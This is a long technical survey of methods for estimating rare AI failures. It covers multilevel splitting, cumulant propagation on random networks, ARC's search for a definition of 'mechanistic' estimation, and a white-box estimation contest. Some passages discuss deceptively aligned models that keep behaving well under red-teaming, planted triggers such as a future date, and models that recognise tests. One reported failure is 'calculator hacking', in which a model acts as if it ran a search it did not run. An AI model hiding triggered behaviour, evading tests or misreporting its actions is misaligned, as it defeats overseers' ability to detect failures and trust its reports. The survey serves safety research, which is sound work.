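Multilevel splitting moves the testing towards the rare event in stages, so it doesn't have to extend a curve beyond the data. It works on a model's outputs as well as its activations, if the tester can score how severe each output is. The tester might start with 1,000 random inputs, keep the 100 with the most severe outputs, alter those to produce 900 more inputs whose outputs are at least as severe, and repeat. Six stages that each keep one in ten reach a probability of one in a million, and take 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 runs. If all the runs in each stage were independent, the relative error would be about 23%, and random sampling would need more than 18 million runs to match it. Altered copies resemble one another, so the true error is larger, but splitting still needs far fewer runs than random sampling to reach the same error.

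Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied this method to models they could access only through prompts. The rare event was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the levels were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens, and the estimated probability was 3.35 × 10⁻⁴ after 3,700 runs. The same number of ordinary runs would have produced about one such answer. In four cases where they also sampled directly, the average splitting estimate fell within the direct estimate's margin of error.

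That check covers only events common enough to sample, and Eshra and colleagues make no claim about accuracy for much rarer ones. Their prompts were also artificial strings of words that they generated with the help of a small language model. Switching to a different small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100, because it changed the distribution of inputs. They therefore present the results as a way to compare models, not to predict how often users will see runaway answers.

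Splitting is easy to apply to length because length comes in degrees. When a detector gives only a yes or no, Liu and colleagues get the graded signal that splitting needs from the model's internal state as it writes. They always sample from the original model, so they don't have to train a separate one to produce failures.

### Failures with a separate cause

Fitting a tail assumes that the near-failures in a test have the same cause as the failures the test missed. This is often reasonable for ordinary faults. For example, a request that almost gets past a model's refusal training is probably similar to one that succeeds. But a trigger deliberately planted in the model can cause failures that don't share a cause with the near-failures.

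In the forecast above, suppose that one query in a million also contains a trigger on which the model always fails. A test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of including one, so the fitted line would almost certainly be unchanged. It would still give the worst of a million queries a 1 in 15 chance of failure, but about 63% of samples of a million queries would contain one that fails every time. More careful fitting wouldn't help, since none of the test scores is related to the trigger.

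Splitting has the same weakness if inputs close to the trigger don't change the model's behavior. A model that starts misbehaving in 2032 might behave perfectly when the date is 2031, so its outputs would not lead the tester towards the right year. Selecting the most severe outputs would lead to some other fault. Internal signals might help if part of the model tracks how close the date is, but a trigger such as a password may give no signal until the whole password is correct.

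In 2024, the Alignment Research Center made a similar case against relying on search. A deceptively aligned model might keep behaving well even through extensive adversarial training, or it might wait for an input that no red team can construct, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve eventually. Either way, the developer would have no examples of the failure to train on.

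ARC would instead treat the red team as a random process that produces inputs, and estimate its chance of success. If a deceptive model mistakes a red team's input for a real one one time in a billion, a million attempts would almost certainly fail to expose it. But even a rough estimate could be enough to distinguish it from a benign model, whose chance of failure ARC expects to be far lower because catastrophic actions are too complex to happen by accident. Such an estimate would therefore be useful, but that doesn't make it any easier to calculate.

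### Failures that nobody planned

A deliberate trigger is the worst case for search and tail statistics, but much harmful behaviour may be unplanned. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied 12 features of 11 test environments and measured how each affected unsanctioned behaviour in 23 language models. Half of the features gave the model strategic reasons to act. These explained the behaviour about as well as the other half did, and they didn't matter more in more capable models. The results support working on non-strategic causes, though strategic causes also account for a large share of the behaviour. The study also found some evidence that models are becoming more sensitive to conflicts between goals. It didn't examine very rare failures, where the balance between strategic and non-strategic causes could be different.

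Developers can also make tests harder for models to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has a new model write the next reply. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of conventional test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

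Across three releases, the predicted failure rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the rates observed after release. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that rates would stay the same as in the previous release, but they were better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially.

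Replaying conversations weakens ARC's objection about models that recognise tests. It helps less with triggers, because a recorded conversation can't contain an event that hasn't happened yet. It is also still random sampling, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a million replayed conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million.

Search and estimation can also be combined without the full method that ARC hopes to build. ARC's plan to train a model against its estimated failure probability is a form of relaxed adversarial training, in which the attacker looks for risky distributions of inputs instead of single failing inputs. The estimate doesn't have to be an accurate probability for this, as long as lowering it makes the model safer. Much simpler estimators than the one ARC wants might be good enough, such as a splitting estimate or a crude model of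 the network's activations. As in ARC's version, the model might learn to lower the estimate without becoming safer, but researchers can test for that now. They could plant a trigger in a model, keep it out of all the training inputs, and check whether lowering the estimate makes the planted behaviour rarer.

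## Whether an undefined standard can guide research

ARC has no definition of "mechanistic", so it is harder to check whether an estimate is mechanistic than whether a developer has run a random sample or hired a red team. But ARC says that its researchers have "strong enough opinions about what counts" to work by. According to Hilton, by October 2025 they saw "very few edge cases", but they couldn't yet write a definition that outsiders could apply. Without a definition, ARC might reject a good method for no clear reason, or accept a method that is really a form of sampling.

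### Where ARC's two tests disagree

The rough guide in ARC's 2025 post is whether a method avoids random and pseudorandom sampling. (Pseudorandom numbers come from a fixed procedure but look random.) Winer's no-extrapolation rule excludes any method that assumes, at any point, that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Importance sampling fails both tests, and Hilton counts it as random sampling for a slightly different problem. Cumulant propagation, the method behind ARC's results on random networks, passes both. It calculates means, covariances and similar statistics one layer at a time, without running the network on any input. The tests often disagree on methods that fall between these two clear cases.

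| Method | Avoids random and pseudorandom sampling? | Obeys the no-extrapolation rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging outputs on random inputs | No | No |
| Importance sampling | No | No |
| Checking random inputs and leaving the rest at a calculated value | No | Yes |
| Using random inputs only to learn about the data | No | Yes |
| Averaging outputs on quasi-random or other well-spread points | Yes | Only with a reason why unseen outputs should be similar |
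| Cumulant propagation | Yes | Yes |

The estimate for the Liouville function by ARC's Winer belongs in the third row if the estimator picks the numbers to check at random. The fourth row is there because Winer accepts samples as a source of facts about the data. Suppose that inputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean that is actually 0, and that a model fails on inputs above 3. The true failure probability is 0.00135. Counting failures among 100 random inputs gives a typical error of about 0.0037. Using the same 100 inputs to estimate the mean, then calculating the area under the curve above 3, gives a typical error of about 0.00045, roughly eight times smaller.

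Quasi-random points raise the opposite problem. A formula spreads them evenly over the space of inputs, without the gaps and clusters that random points have by chance. They are neither random nor pseudorandom, so they satisfy the rough guide. But treating the average output at these points as the overall average seems to assume that the model behaves similarly between them.

Sometimes a proof can replace that assumption. For a function f of one number between 0 and 1, a standard theorem guarantees that

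error ≤ V(f) × D,

where V(f), the variation, is the total of all the rises and falls in f, and D, the discrepancy, measures how unevenly the points are spread. A hundred points at the centres of equal intervals have D = 1/200. Suppose f is 1 on a stretch one-thousandth wide that lies between two of the points, and 0 everywhere else. All 100 tests return 0. Since f rises by 1 and falls by 1, V(f) is 2, and the theorem limits the error to 0.01. The true error is 0.001.

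Someone who had worked out V(f) from the function's structure could report an average between 0 and 0.01 without extrapolating, while someone who ran the same 100 tests and simply reported 0 would be extrapolating. Whether a method obeys Winer's rule therefore depends on the justification for its estimate as well as on its algorithm, so reading the code may not be enough to tell. The theorem is also little help with rare failures, because with two or more input dimensions, a detector that jumps between 0 and 1 can have infinite variation, which makes the limit infinite too.

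A harder case came up in ARC's 2026 contest on random networks. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry that ran every network on the same 66,048 points and averaged the outputs. The points come from an algebraic construction, and averaging over them gives the exact average over a sphere for any polynomial of degree five or less. The entrant fixed the points without looking at the weights of the networks in the final test, and calls the switch from randomised points a "mechanistic step".

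This method meets the rough guide but appears to break Winer's rule. A 32-layer network is not a polynomial of degree five, so its average at the chosen points doesn't determine its average elsewhere. Another entrant spread points over the sphere by a different method and, in *Notes on the Problem (Phase 1)*, judged them "essentially no better than naive Monte Carlo samples".

However, one defence is that the design of the contest networks gives a reason to expect unseen outputs to resemble seen ones. The networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. When two inputs at right angles to each other pass through a very wide random network of this kind, their outputs are correlated across random choices of the weights. The correlation is 0.32 with one ReLU layer, 0.49 with two and 0.60 with three, and it approaches 1 as the network gets deeper. This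 argument applies to typical random networks and might fail for a particular trained one. But ARC's guarantee for cumulant propagation is also an average over random weights, so ARC can't reject the defence on that ground alone.

ARC expected the best algorithms to be mechanistic. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports that an improved version of cumulant propagation still had 7.94 times the error of averaging over fixed points like these. This result fits ARC's expectation if such averaging is mechanistic, but counts against the expectation if it is sampling.

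Wu and colleagues use a narrower term, "sample-free", for their own estimators. If it means never running the network on an input, anyone can check whether an estimator qualifies. But that definition would exclude the 1,024 checks in ARC's circuit example, which ARC considers mechanistic.

### Attempts at a definition

ARC has been trying to replace these judgements with mathematics since 2022. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu described a "heuristic estimator", ARC's earlier name for a mechanistic estimator. It is an algorithm G that takes a precisely stated quantity Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns a best guess, G(Y | Π). It treats quantities as independent unless Π includes an argument that they are connected.

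ARC later illustrated this with the task of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no arguments, G estimates each of the 20 digits as 4.5, for a total of 90. Adding a calculation of √101 as an argument shows that its digit is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. Adding a calculation of √102, whose digit is 4, returns the estimate to 90. Neither argument changes the estimates for the remaining digits.

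ARC still accepts two formal requirements for G. One is linearity:

G(aX + bY | Π) = aG(X | Π) + bG(Y | Π).

The other requirement is respect for proofs. If someone proves that Y can't be negative and gives G the proof, G must not return a negative estimate. These requirements aren't enough, because some estimators meet both and still behave unreasonably. The 2022 paper left open whether a good general estimator exists.

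ARC also hoped to use the framework to define a "mechanistic anomaly", a good-looking output that a model produces for an unusual reason (discussed in Filan 2023, an interview with Xu). In June 2026, ARC's Winer wrote that nobody had managed to turn this idea into a well-defined conjecture.

Work that ARC published in 2024 tried to add the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. A person who expects to raise an estimate tomorrow should raise it today. Probability theory has an exact version of this idea, the law of iterated expectations, and ARC looked for an equivalent. The most direct translation is

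G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′),

where Π′ is part of Π. In other words, an estimator that has seen only some of the arguments should expect its later estimate to equal its current one. But G could satisfy this by treating questions about itself as a special case, and the equation says little about what G should do with ordinary quantities.

ARC therefore replaced the outer G with an actual average over a distribution of problems. It called an estimator "accurate" with respect to a predictor X if

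average of [Y − G(Y | Π)] × X = 0.

If this average were not zero, adding some multiple of X to the estimate would reduce its error. Two simple problems revealed difficulties with the accuracy requirement, which had seemed modest.

One problem was to estimate the average product of several correlated, normally distributed variables. ARC had partial estimates that were easy to compute and wanted to combine them by linear regression, which would guarantee accuracy. It proved that finding the exact regression weights can be as hard as 3SAT, a standard problem with no known efficient algorithm.

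The other was to estimate the permanent of a matrix. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. Rough estimates come from half the product of the row sums, R, half the product of the column sums, K, and an eighth of the square of the total, T. If the entries are independent draws from a standard bell curve, the least-squares combination without a constant term is

0.8(R + K) − 0.4T.

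For a matrix containing one 1 and three 0s, R and K are 0 and T is 1/8, so the combined estimate is −0.05. But a matrix with no negative entries can't have a negative permanent. ARC knew of a more sensible formula, RK/T, which is never negative for such matrices, but that formula isn't accurate in the required sense over any natural distribution. ARC concluded that accuracy was the wrong requirement, and left open how to formalise the principle behind that requirement.

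ARC's 2025 paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* instead conjectures that a program for checking arguments exists, without defining a good argument. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which the output always determines the input. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

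There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If C behaved like a random permutation, each would have a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing an output that ends the same way. About 2ⁿ of them should do so, and the chance that none does is roughly e^(−2ⁿ). For n = 10, this is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. ARC's intuition is that any circuit with this property must have some structure that accounts for it. The conjecture is that there is a checking algorithm V, with a running time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size, such that:

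- for every circuit C with the property, some reasonably short advice π makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The 99% makes the conjecture much less demanding. If V had to reject all advice for every circuit without the property, the conjecture would imply short proofs for a large class of statements that most complexity theorists think have none.

This conjecture concerns ARC's belief that very unlikely behaviour has a short explanation. Its terms are all exact, so someone could prove or refute it. But it involves no estimates, and even after a proof, researchers would still have to decide what "mechanistic" means and which estimation methods are legitimate.

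In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) moved the question from circuits to neural networks. To recognise a coincidence, researchers need a random network whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Dunbar and Aaronson showed that wide random networks have this property exactly when their activation function, the rule each unit applies to its input, is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard bell curve. ReLU doesn't qualify because it averages about 0.4, which is also why the outputs in the contest networks are correlated. Subtracting that average from ReLU fixes the problem. The result provides a suitable starting point for the conjecture in neural networks but doesn't prove it.

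Christiano's 2026 version adds a computing budget, m, to the 2022 framework, so the estimator becomes Gₘ(X | π). The estimator uses this budget to work out unstructured details, so the explanation π doesn't have to list them, and for random quantities π can be empty. For a network with a trillion parameters, he wants a single explanation of about the same size that helps answer typical questions, plus n more bits of advice for a very specific question that takes n bits to state. This makes the estimator's job clearer but still doesn't define "mechanistic".

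### Doubts from former insiders

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, doubts that ARC can find a formal language for heuristic arguments. Such a language would have to allow for facts that have no deeper explanation inside the model, such as "Obama" often following "Barack", without letting "the model behaves well" count as one. An ARC researcher replied that the aim did seem "incredibly daunting and ambitious" but was still promising. Christiano later answered that ARC now wants to explain everything in a purely computational system, such as two programs playing chess. That avoids the problem for such systems, but not for a model trained on real data.

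Dmitry Vaintrob spent about three months at ARC and left thinking its main idea was a mistake. ARC wanted one language that would combine logical proof with statistical reasoning. Vaintrob accepted that mathematicians use both, but didn't think this pointed to a shared theory. He argued that DNA interests both chemists and information theorists, yet nobody concludes that the two fields must be one subject.

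A conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson partly changed Vaintrob's mind. A circuit might always output 0 because one part of it checks cases of the Riemann hypothesis and the hypothesis is true, so a full explanation would need a theorem. Another circuit might almost never output a particular string because it scrambles its input like a random function, so the explanation would be statistical. A general account of surprising circuits would need both kinds of explanation, so Vaintrob now thinks ARC has found an interesting class of questions.

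He still expects any sufficiently ambitious version to fail. Some true statements have no proof in a given logical system, and cryptography can hide the reason for a circuit's behaviour from anyone without a secret key.

### Concepts that worked before anyone defined them

ARC's position has precedents in the history of mathematics. People followed algorithms for thousands of years before Alan Turing defined computability in 1936. They calculated probabilities for centuries before Andrei Kolmogorov gave probability its standard axioms in 1933, and engineers sent information by telegraph long before Claude Shannon showed how to measure it in 1948.

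Researchers in agent foundations, who study what it means to reason well or pursue a goal, often appeal to this kind of history. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described its aim in 2018 as "deconfusion". His example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but which students can now discuss coherently using later concepts. In 2022, the researcher John Wentworth argued for finding the "true names" of concepts, meaning definitions that still work when something is optimising against them. Mutual information is one example. If two variables have zero mutual information, nobody can learn anything about one from the other, whereas variables with zero correlation can still depend on each other.

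ARC's closest comparison is with mathematical proof. It describes a heuristic estimator as a generalised proof checker, and mathematicians wrote proofs for more than two thousand years before logicians defined formal proof. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano argues that people have eventually explained almost every surprising computation. This supports the view that explanations exist, but not that anyone will find a general definition of explanation. Physicists, for example, can explain why billiard balls drift to one side of a table without defining "explanation".

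The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called replacing a vague concept with an exact one "explication". In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he wrote that the new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful, and as simple as the other requirements allow. A fruitful concept helps people state general laws or prove theorems. By these standards, Winer's rule is close to what ARC means by "mechanistic" but not exact. A ban on random sampling is simpler and more exact, but it misclassifies several cases. The circuit conjecture is fully exact but addresses a different question.

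The best-known examples are successes, which makes the historical argument look stronger than it is. Carnap's own attempt to turn inductive reasoning into a branch of logic did not succeed. For observations with two possible results, one family of his rules predicts the chance of a 1 as

(k + λ/2) / (n + λ),

where k of the n observations so far were 1s. If λ is 0, the prediction is simply the observed average. A larger λ gives more weight to the starting guess of one half. After 100 checks that all return 1, the prediction is 1 when λ is 0, about 0.99 when λ is 2, and close to 0.5 when λ is very large. Random sampling corresponds to one end of this scale, and a mechanistic estimator with a starting guess of one half and no further explanation corresponds to the other.

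Carnap found no purely logical reason to choose one λ over another. Nelson Goodman then showed that predictions also depend on how people describe what they have seen. Every emerald examined so far is green. It is also "grue", which means green if first examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Both descriptions fit the evidence, but they lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Anyone relying on the test record of Hilton's model, which behaves well until 2032, faces the same difficulty. ARC avoids it by refusing to change the estimate for unseen inputs without an explanation, but then it has to decide what counts as an explanation.

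Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim tried to define scientific explanation in 1948. In their account, explaining a fact means deducing it from general laws and particular conditions. For example, the height of a flagpole and the angle of the sun explain the length of its shadow. But people can also deduce the flagpole's height from the shadow and the sun's angle, even though the shadow doesn't explain why the flagpole is that tall. Philosophers have proposed many repairs, but none has won general agreement. ARC informally describes a mechanistic estimate as one deduced from the model's structure. This description has a similar weakness, because a valid deduction need not give the reason for its result. The trivial explanation π that just contains the answer is an extreme example.

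The successful concepts had several advantages. People already agreed on the clear cases, such as long division being an algorithm or a fair die having a one-in-six chance of landing on any side. Different definitions also turned out to be equivalent, as when Alonzo Church and Turing defined computability in very different ways in 1936 but picked out the same functions. The new definitions soon led to important theorems. Turing used his to prove that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary statement follows from the rules of logic.

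People agree moderately well on which cases count as "mechanistic". Hilton reports little disagreement within ARC, but ARC's understanding of the term seems hard to pass on. Matolcsi volunteered to write public accounts of ARC's plans, and says he never fully managed to describe them in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu. In the contest entry with fixed points, an outsider applies the word to a method that may break Winer's rule.

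Definitions of "mechanistic" often disagree. ARC's own two tests conflict in half the rows of the table, and researchers who try to make neural networks understandable to people use the word differently from ARC. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, calls for explanations that are causal, falsifiable and about what is really inside the model. ARC asks only that an explanation support good estimates, even if no human can read it. When an audience member asked Hilton about a definition based on tracing a path through a graph of the network, he replied that some of ARC's methods don't seem to involve such a graph.

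Wu and colleagues didn't need a definition of "mechanistic" to prove that particular estimators beat sampling on wide random networks. But proving a limit on all mechanistic estimators would require one. Turing could show that some problems have no algorithm because he had defined what an algorithm was. Until ARC defines "mechanistic", nobody can prove that a given task has no good mechanistic estimator, which would be one way to discover that the project is impossible.

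The history of probability gives ARC some encouragement, because mathematicians proved important theorems before they had settled the foundations. Jacob Bernoulli's law of large numbers was published in 1713, 220 years before Kolmogorov's axioms, and people still disagree about what a probability is. But Carnap's inductive logic also had clear cases and theorems, and it fell short of its goal, so having both doesn't guarantee success.

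A partial definition might be enough for now. Before 1936, logicians had an exact definition of the primitive recursive functions, which are all computable but don't include every computable function. Deduction–projection estimators give ARC a similar partial definition. They model each layer in turn, keeping only the best fit from a fixed family of distributions. ARC counts them all as mechanistic, and outsiders can recognise them, but ARC wants the word to cover other estimators too.

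### What a good score leaves unguarded

ARC replies that it can measure progress without a definition. Researchers can measure an estimator's error and the computation it uses, whatever the method is called. ARC let contest entrants use any method, including sampling, and Hilton proposes judging an explanation by the estimates it makes possible. Christiano adds that ARC's sense of "explain" is already "fairly precise", enough to make it obvious that ARC can't yet explain even some very small trained networks.

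This is a good answer for research on random networks, where anyone can compare an estimate with the true average. It works less well for trained networks, because a method can score well through the kind of extrapolation that ARC wants to avoid. In the contest's warm-up round, the best entries appeared to combine cumulant propagation with small learned networks that refined its estimates. The learned part works because the test networks resemble those it was trained on, which is harmless when all of them come from the same known random distribution. But one reason ARC gave for not running a contest on trained networks was that entrants could fit predictors in advance that mechanistic methods would find hard to beat. Such a predictor could score well and then fail on a deceptive model unlike any in its training data.

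The larger gap concerns failures too rare to count. Suppose an estimator comes within 10% of the true failure rate on 1,000 models whose failures are common enough to measure. A developer then applies it to a new model and gets an estimate of 10⁻¹², which no practical sample could check. Trusting the estimate because of this record means assuming that the estimator's unseen behaviour resembles its seen behaviour, and Winer's rule forbids that assumption "for any object". The developer needs another reason to trust the estimate. ARC's reason would be that the estimator is mechanistic, but the score was supposed to make it unnecessary to define "mechanistic".

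Researchers could reduce the uncertainty by building test models with triggers of known probability, such as the 40-bit hash condition. No feasible sample could estimate that probability accurately, so an estimator that got it right would have done something sampling cannot. Success on many such triggers would be good but inductive evidence about triggers that nobody planted. A theorem could give stronger assurance for an exactly defined class of estimators and models, even if "mechanistic" stayed vague. The theorem would have to cover trained networks, but the guarantee Wu and colleagues proved applies only to wide random ones.

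## What mechanistic estimates achieve on random networks

ARC's approach has worked best so far on random networks. These networks have no learned structure, so the estimator doesn't need an explanation of them. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues found that calculation beats sampling on wide enough networks. ARC compares this result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which is much harder, would be to update the method after each step of training.

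The networks have L hidden layers of n ReLU units each. Each weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and each input coordinate is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The estimator receives the weights of one network and must return that network's average output over all inputs.

### How cumulant propagation works

Cumulant propagation passes a summary of the activations' distribution through the network, one layer at a time. The summary consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are the means and second-order cumulants are the covariances, so for two activations

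average of XᵢXⱼ = (mean of Xᵢ)(mean of Xⱼ) + covariance of Xᵢ and Xⱼ.

Third-order cumulants describe lopsidedness in single activations and in groups of two or three. All cumulants above second order are zero for a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in any number of dimensions), so they measure how far the activations' distribution is from Gaussian. The algorithm tracks cumulants up to a maximum order K and treats most of the higher ones as zero.

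It starts with the input, whose means are 0 and whose covariance matrix is the identity. At each layer it then takes two steps.

The first step, multiplying by the weights, is exact. If the activations have mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, then multiplying by a weight matrix W gives them mean Wμ and covariance WΣWᵀ. Transforming a third-order cumulant takes three copies of W, and so on for higher orders.

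The second is to apply the ReLU, which is harder because it bends the distribution. The algorithm rewrites the ReLU as a Hermite expansion, a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another under a bell curve. The first coefficient is the ReLU's average value, the next is its average slope, and the one after that measures its average curvature. For a neuron whose input Z has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, these are

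σ/√(2π), 1/2 and 1/(σ√(2π)).

For a single neuron, the first coefficient is the average output. The ReLU keeps the positive half of the bell curve and replaces the negative half with zeros, so this average is exactly σ/√(2π), or about 0.40σ, and can be calculated without sampling.

The other coefficients give the covariance between two neurons' outputs. If both inputs have variance 1 and their covariance is c, the output covariance is

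c/4 + c²/(4π) + smaller terms.

For c = 0.1 this is 0.0250 + 0.0008, which is correct to four decimal places. The second-order version of the algorithm (K = 2) keeps only the c/4 term, which is a good approximation in a wide network because the covariance between two different neurons is typically of order 1/√n.

The approximation c/4 is bad for a neuron's covariance with itself, which is its variance. There c = 1, so the approximation gives 0.25, but the true value is 0.34. Making the network wider does not reduce this error. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate the variances separately, and make a similar correction at higher orders. They also track one extra number when K is odd, such as the total variance when K = 1. When they removed both adjustments, the error stopped shrinking with width and the method could no longer compete with sampling.

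### Where the error enters

With one hidden layer, the calculation is exact. Errors begin at the second layer because the first layer's outputs are no longer Gaussian.

Suppose a second-layer neuron subtracts one ReLU output from another, where the inputs to those two ReLUs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and σ = 1. The second-layer neuron's input then has mean 0 and variance 0.68. A second-order method treats this input as normally distributed and estimates the neuron's average output as √0.68/√(2π), or about 0.329. The true value is 1/(2√π), about 0.282, so the estimate is 17% too high. The normal distribution fits poorly because the input is exactly zero a quarter of the time, when both first-layer neurons are off.

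For a neuron with 256 such inputs, half added and half subtracted, the same shortcut is only about 0.04% too high, because the sum of many independent terms is close to a bell curve. This is why the method works on wide networks. Tracking third-order cumulants removes part of the remaining error, and tracking fourth-order cumulants removes more. At a fixed depth, the mean squared error is of order 1/nᴷ.

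Each extra order requires much more computation. A network of width n = 256 has 256 means, about 65,000 entries in the covariance matrix, 17 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones. Wu and colleagues store the third and higher orders as combinations of smaller arrays, which cuts the running time by a factor of about n without changing the estimate.

### What Wu and colleagues proved and measured

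To reach a mean squared error of ε², sampling takes time of order n²/ε², because each run takes about n² operations per layer. The best version of cumulant propagation takes time of order n/ε². At width n = 1,000, it would be 1,000 times faster than sampling, apart from the theorem's unspecified constant factors.

The theorem applies to networks whose depth stays fixed as their width grows, and its accuracy is averaged over random weights, not guaranteed for each network. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, so it excludes ReLU, although ARC expects that it could extend the proof. The target ε² must be no larger than order 1/n², but it can't shrink faster than every power of 1/n. For less demanding targets, the theorem shows only that the method matches sampling.

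Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation on ReLU networks of realistic width, using reference values from 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random runs. At width 256, the best versions beat random sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-random points improved on random sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. Cumulant propagation did badly in narrow networks, where raising K sometimes made the estimates worse.

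Depth causes the trouble because each layer adds its own error to the errors it receives. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, measured relative to the variance of a single run, is at most

c × (L/n)ᴷ,

where c depends only on K. Their experiments roughly agree. The error of random sampling doesn't grow with depth at all on this scale, so for any fixed width there will be a depth at which this algorithm loses. ARC believes that a better sample-free algorithm could avoid the problem, but it has not found one.

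### Rare events, training and running time

The result closest to ARC's purpose comes from a test on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a four-layer network with a threshold that returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. They compared third-order propagation with random sampling that used a similar amount of compute, enough for N = 5,695 runs.

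Cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30% when estimating probabilities of about two in a million, which is 100 times lower than 1/N. Random sampling with the same budget of N runs has a relative error of about 1,000% at that level, and would need about six million runs to reduce it to 30%. Cumulant propagation outperformed every other method in the test until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N.

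An error of 30% is small this far into the tail. If a neuron's input were normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.65, its chance of exceeding 3 would be about two in a million. Misjudging the standard deviation by 1% would change that estimate by about 24%.

Still, this is an easy kind of rare event. The chance of exceeding 3 depends on the smooth outer part of a distribution that is already close to a bell curve, and the method describes such distributions well. The result shows that deduction can estimate probabilities that plain sampling can't measure, but a well-designed importance sampler would be a stronger baseline than plain sampling. The network also had no planted trigger, and a hidden backdoor would be a very different problem.

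Wu and colleagues also trained a small network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, adjusting the small network's weights to reduce a calculated estimate of the difference between the two. ARC eventually hopes to train networks on such estimates for safety. The method worked, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training on samples. One likely reason is that the small network stops being random as soon as it starts to learn, and the method has good guarantees only for random networks.

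The comparisons with sampling count arithmetic operations, not running time. ARC acknowledges that its algorithms often take longer to run than random sampling. Most of their operations are matrix multiplications, which computers do very quickly, but the small remainder takes up most of the time. ARC made no serious attempt to speed up that remainder and expects that more engineering would fix the problem. That seems plausible, since the slow part is a small share of the arithmetic, but for now the hundredfold gain is only in the number of operations.

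### Other random problems, and a limit

*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) develops mechanistic estimates that are also competitive with sampling outside neural networks, on several problems with random parameters. One is to estimate how much of space lies on the chosen side of every plane in a random set. This resembles a rare failure that needs many conditions at once. If 20 planes through the centre each cut the space in half independently, only about one point in a million lies on the chosen side of all of them. The other problems include counting the solutions of random logic puzzles and calculating the permanents of random matrices.

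ARC then tried to show that a mechanistic estimator can always beat random sampling, if only slightly. The squared error of sampling falls like 1/N after N samples, so the sum of these errors over N grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. ARC conjectured that there is always a mechanistic estimator whose squared errors fall fast enough for their sum to stay finite. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports such estimators for several random problems, but also a counterexample to the general claim, found by an internal OpenAI model and verified in Lean.

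The matching sampling principle survives because it requires a mechanistic estimator only to do as well as sampling. But ARC can no longer expect an advantage over sampling on every problem. Any advantage has to come from a feature of the problem, such as great width or, as ARC hopes for trained networks, learned structure.

### A contest open to any method

In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) said it expected the best algorithms to be mechanistic. The challenge tested that expectation. AIcrowd, the company that ran the contest with ARC, set the same basic task as Wu and colleagues. Each entry's score was its mean squared error in the final layer multiplied by the share of the computing budget it used, and lower scores were better. A minimum multiplier kept inaccurate entries from winning just by using little compute.

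Phase 1 used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, much deeper than any in the paper by Wu and colleagues. The budget was enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of each network. ARC's expectation did not hold. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best-performing methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling".

jamesrahenry, who had entered a propagation method, surveyed the published entries with AI help and judged pure propagation "closed as a competitor". Adding third-order cumulants brought a 46-fold gain at four layers but only a 1.3-fold gain at 32, where the calculation was also unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes. One entrant traced the problem to errors in the means, which build up because they pass from each layer to the next at almost full size. Another found that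 multiplying the second-order estimates by 0.992 cut their error about threefold, though nobody has worked out where that number comes from.

Improved sampling did much better. The entry by skye_nygaard, which used a fixed set of input points, had about a quarter of the error of ordinary random sampling. In December, Hilton and colleagues wrote that quasi-Monte Carlo estimators, which use well-spread points, are not mechanistic, so these entries count as sampling.

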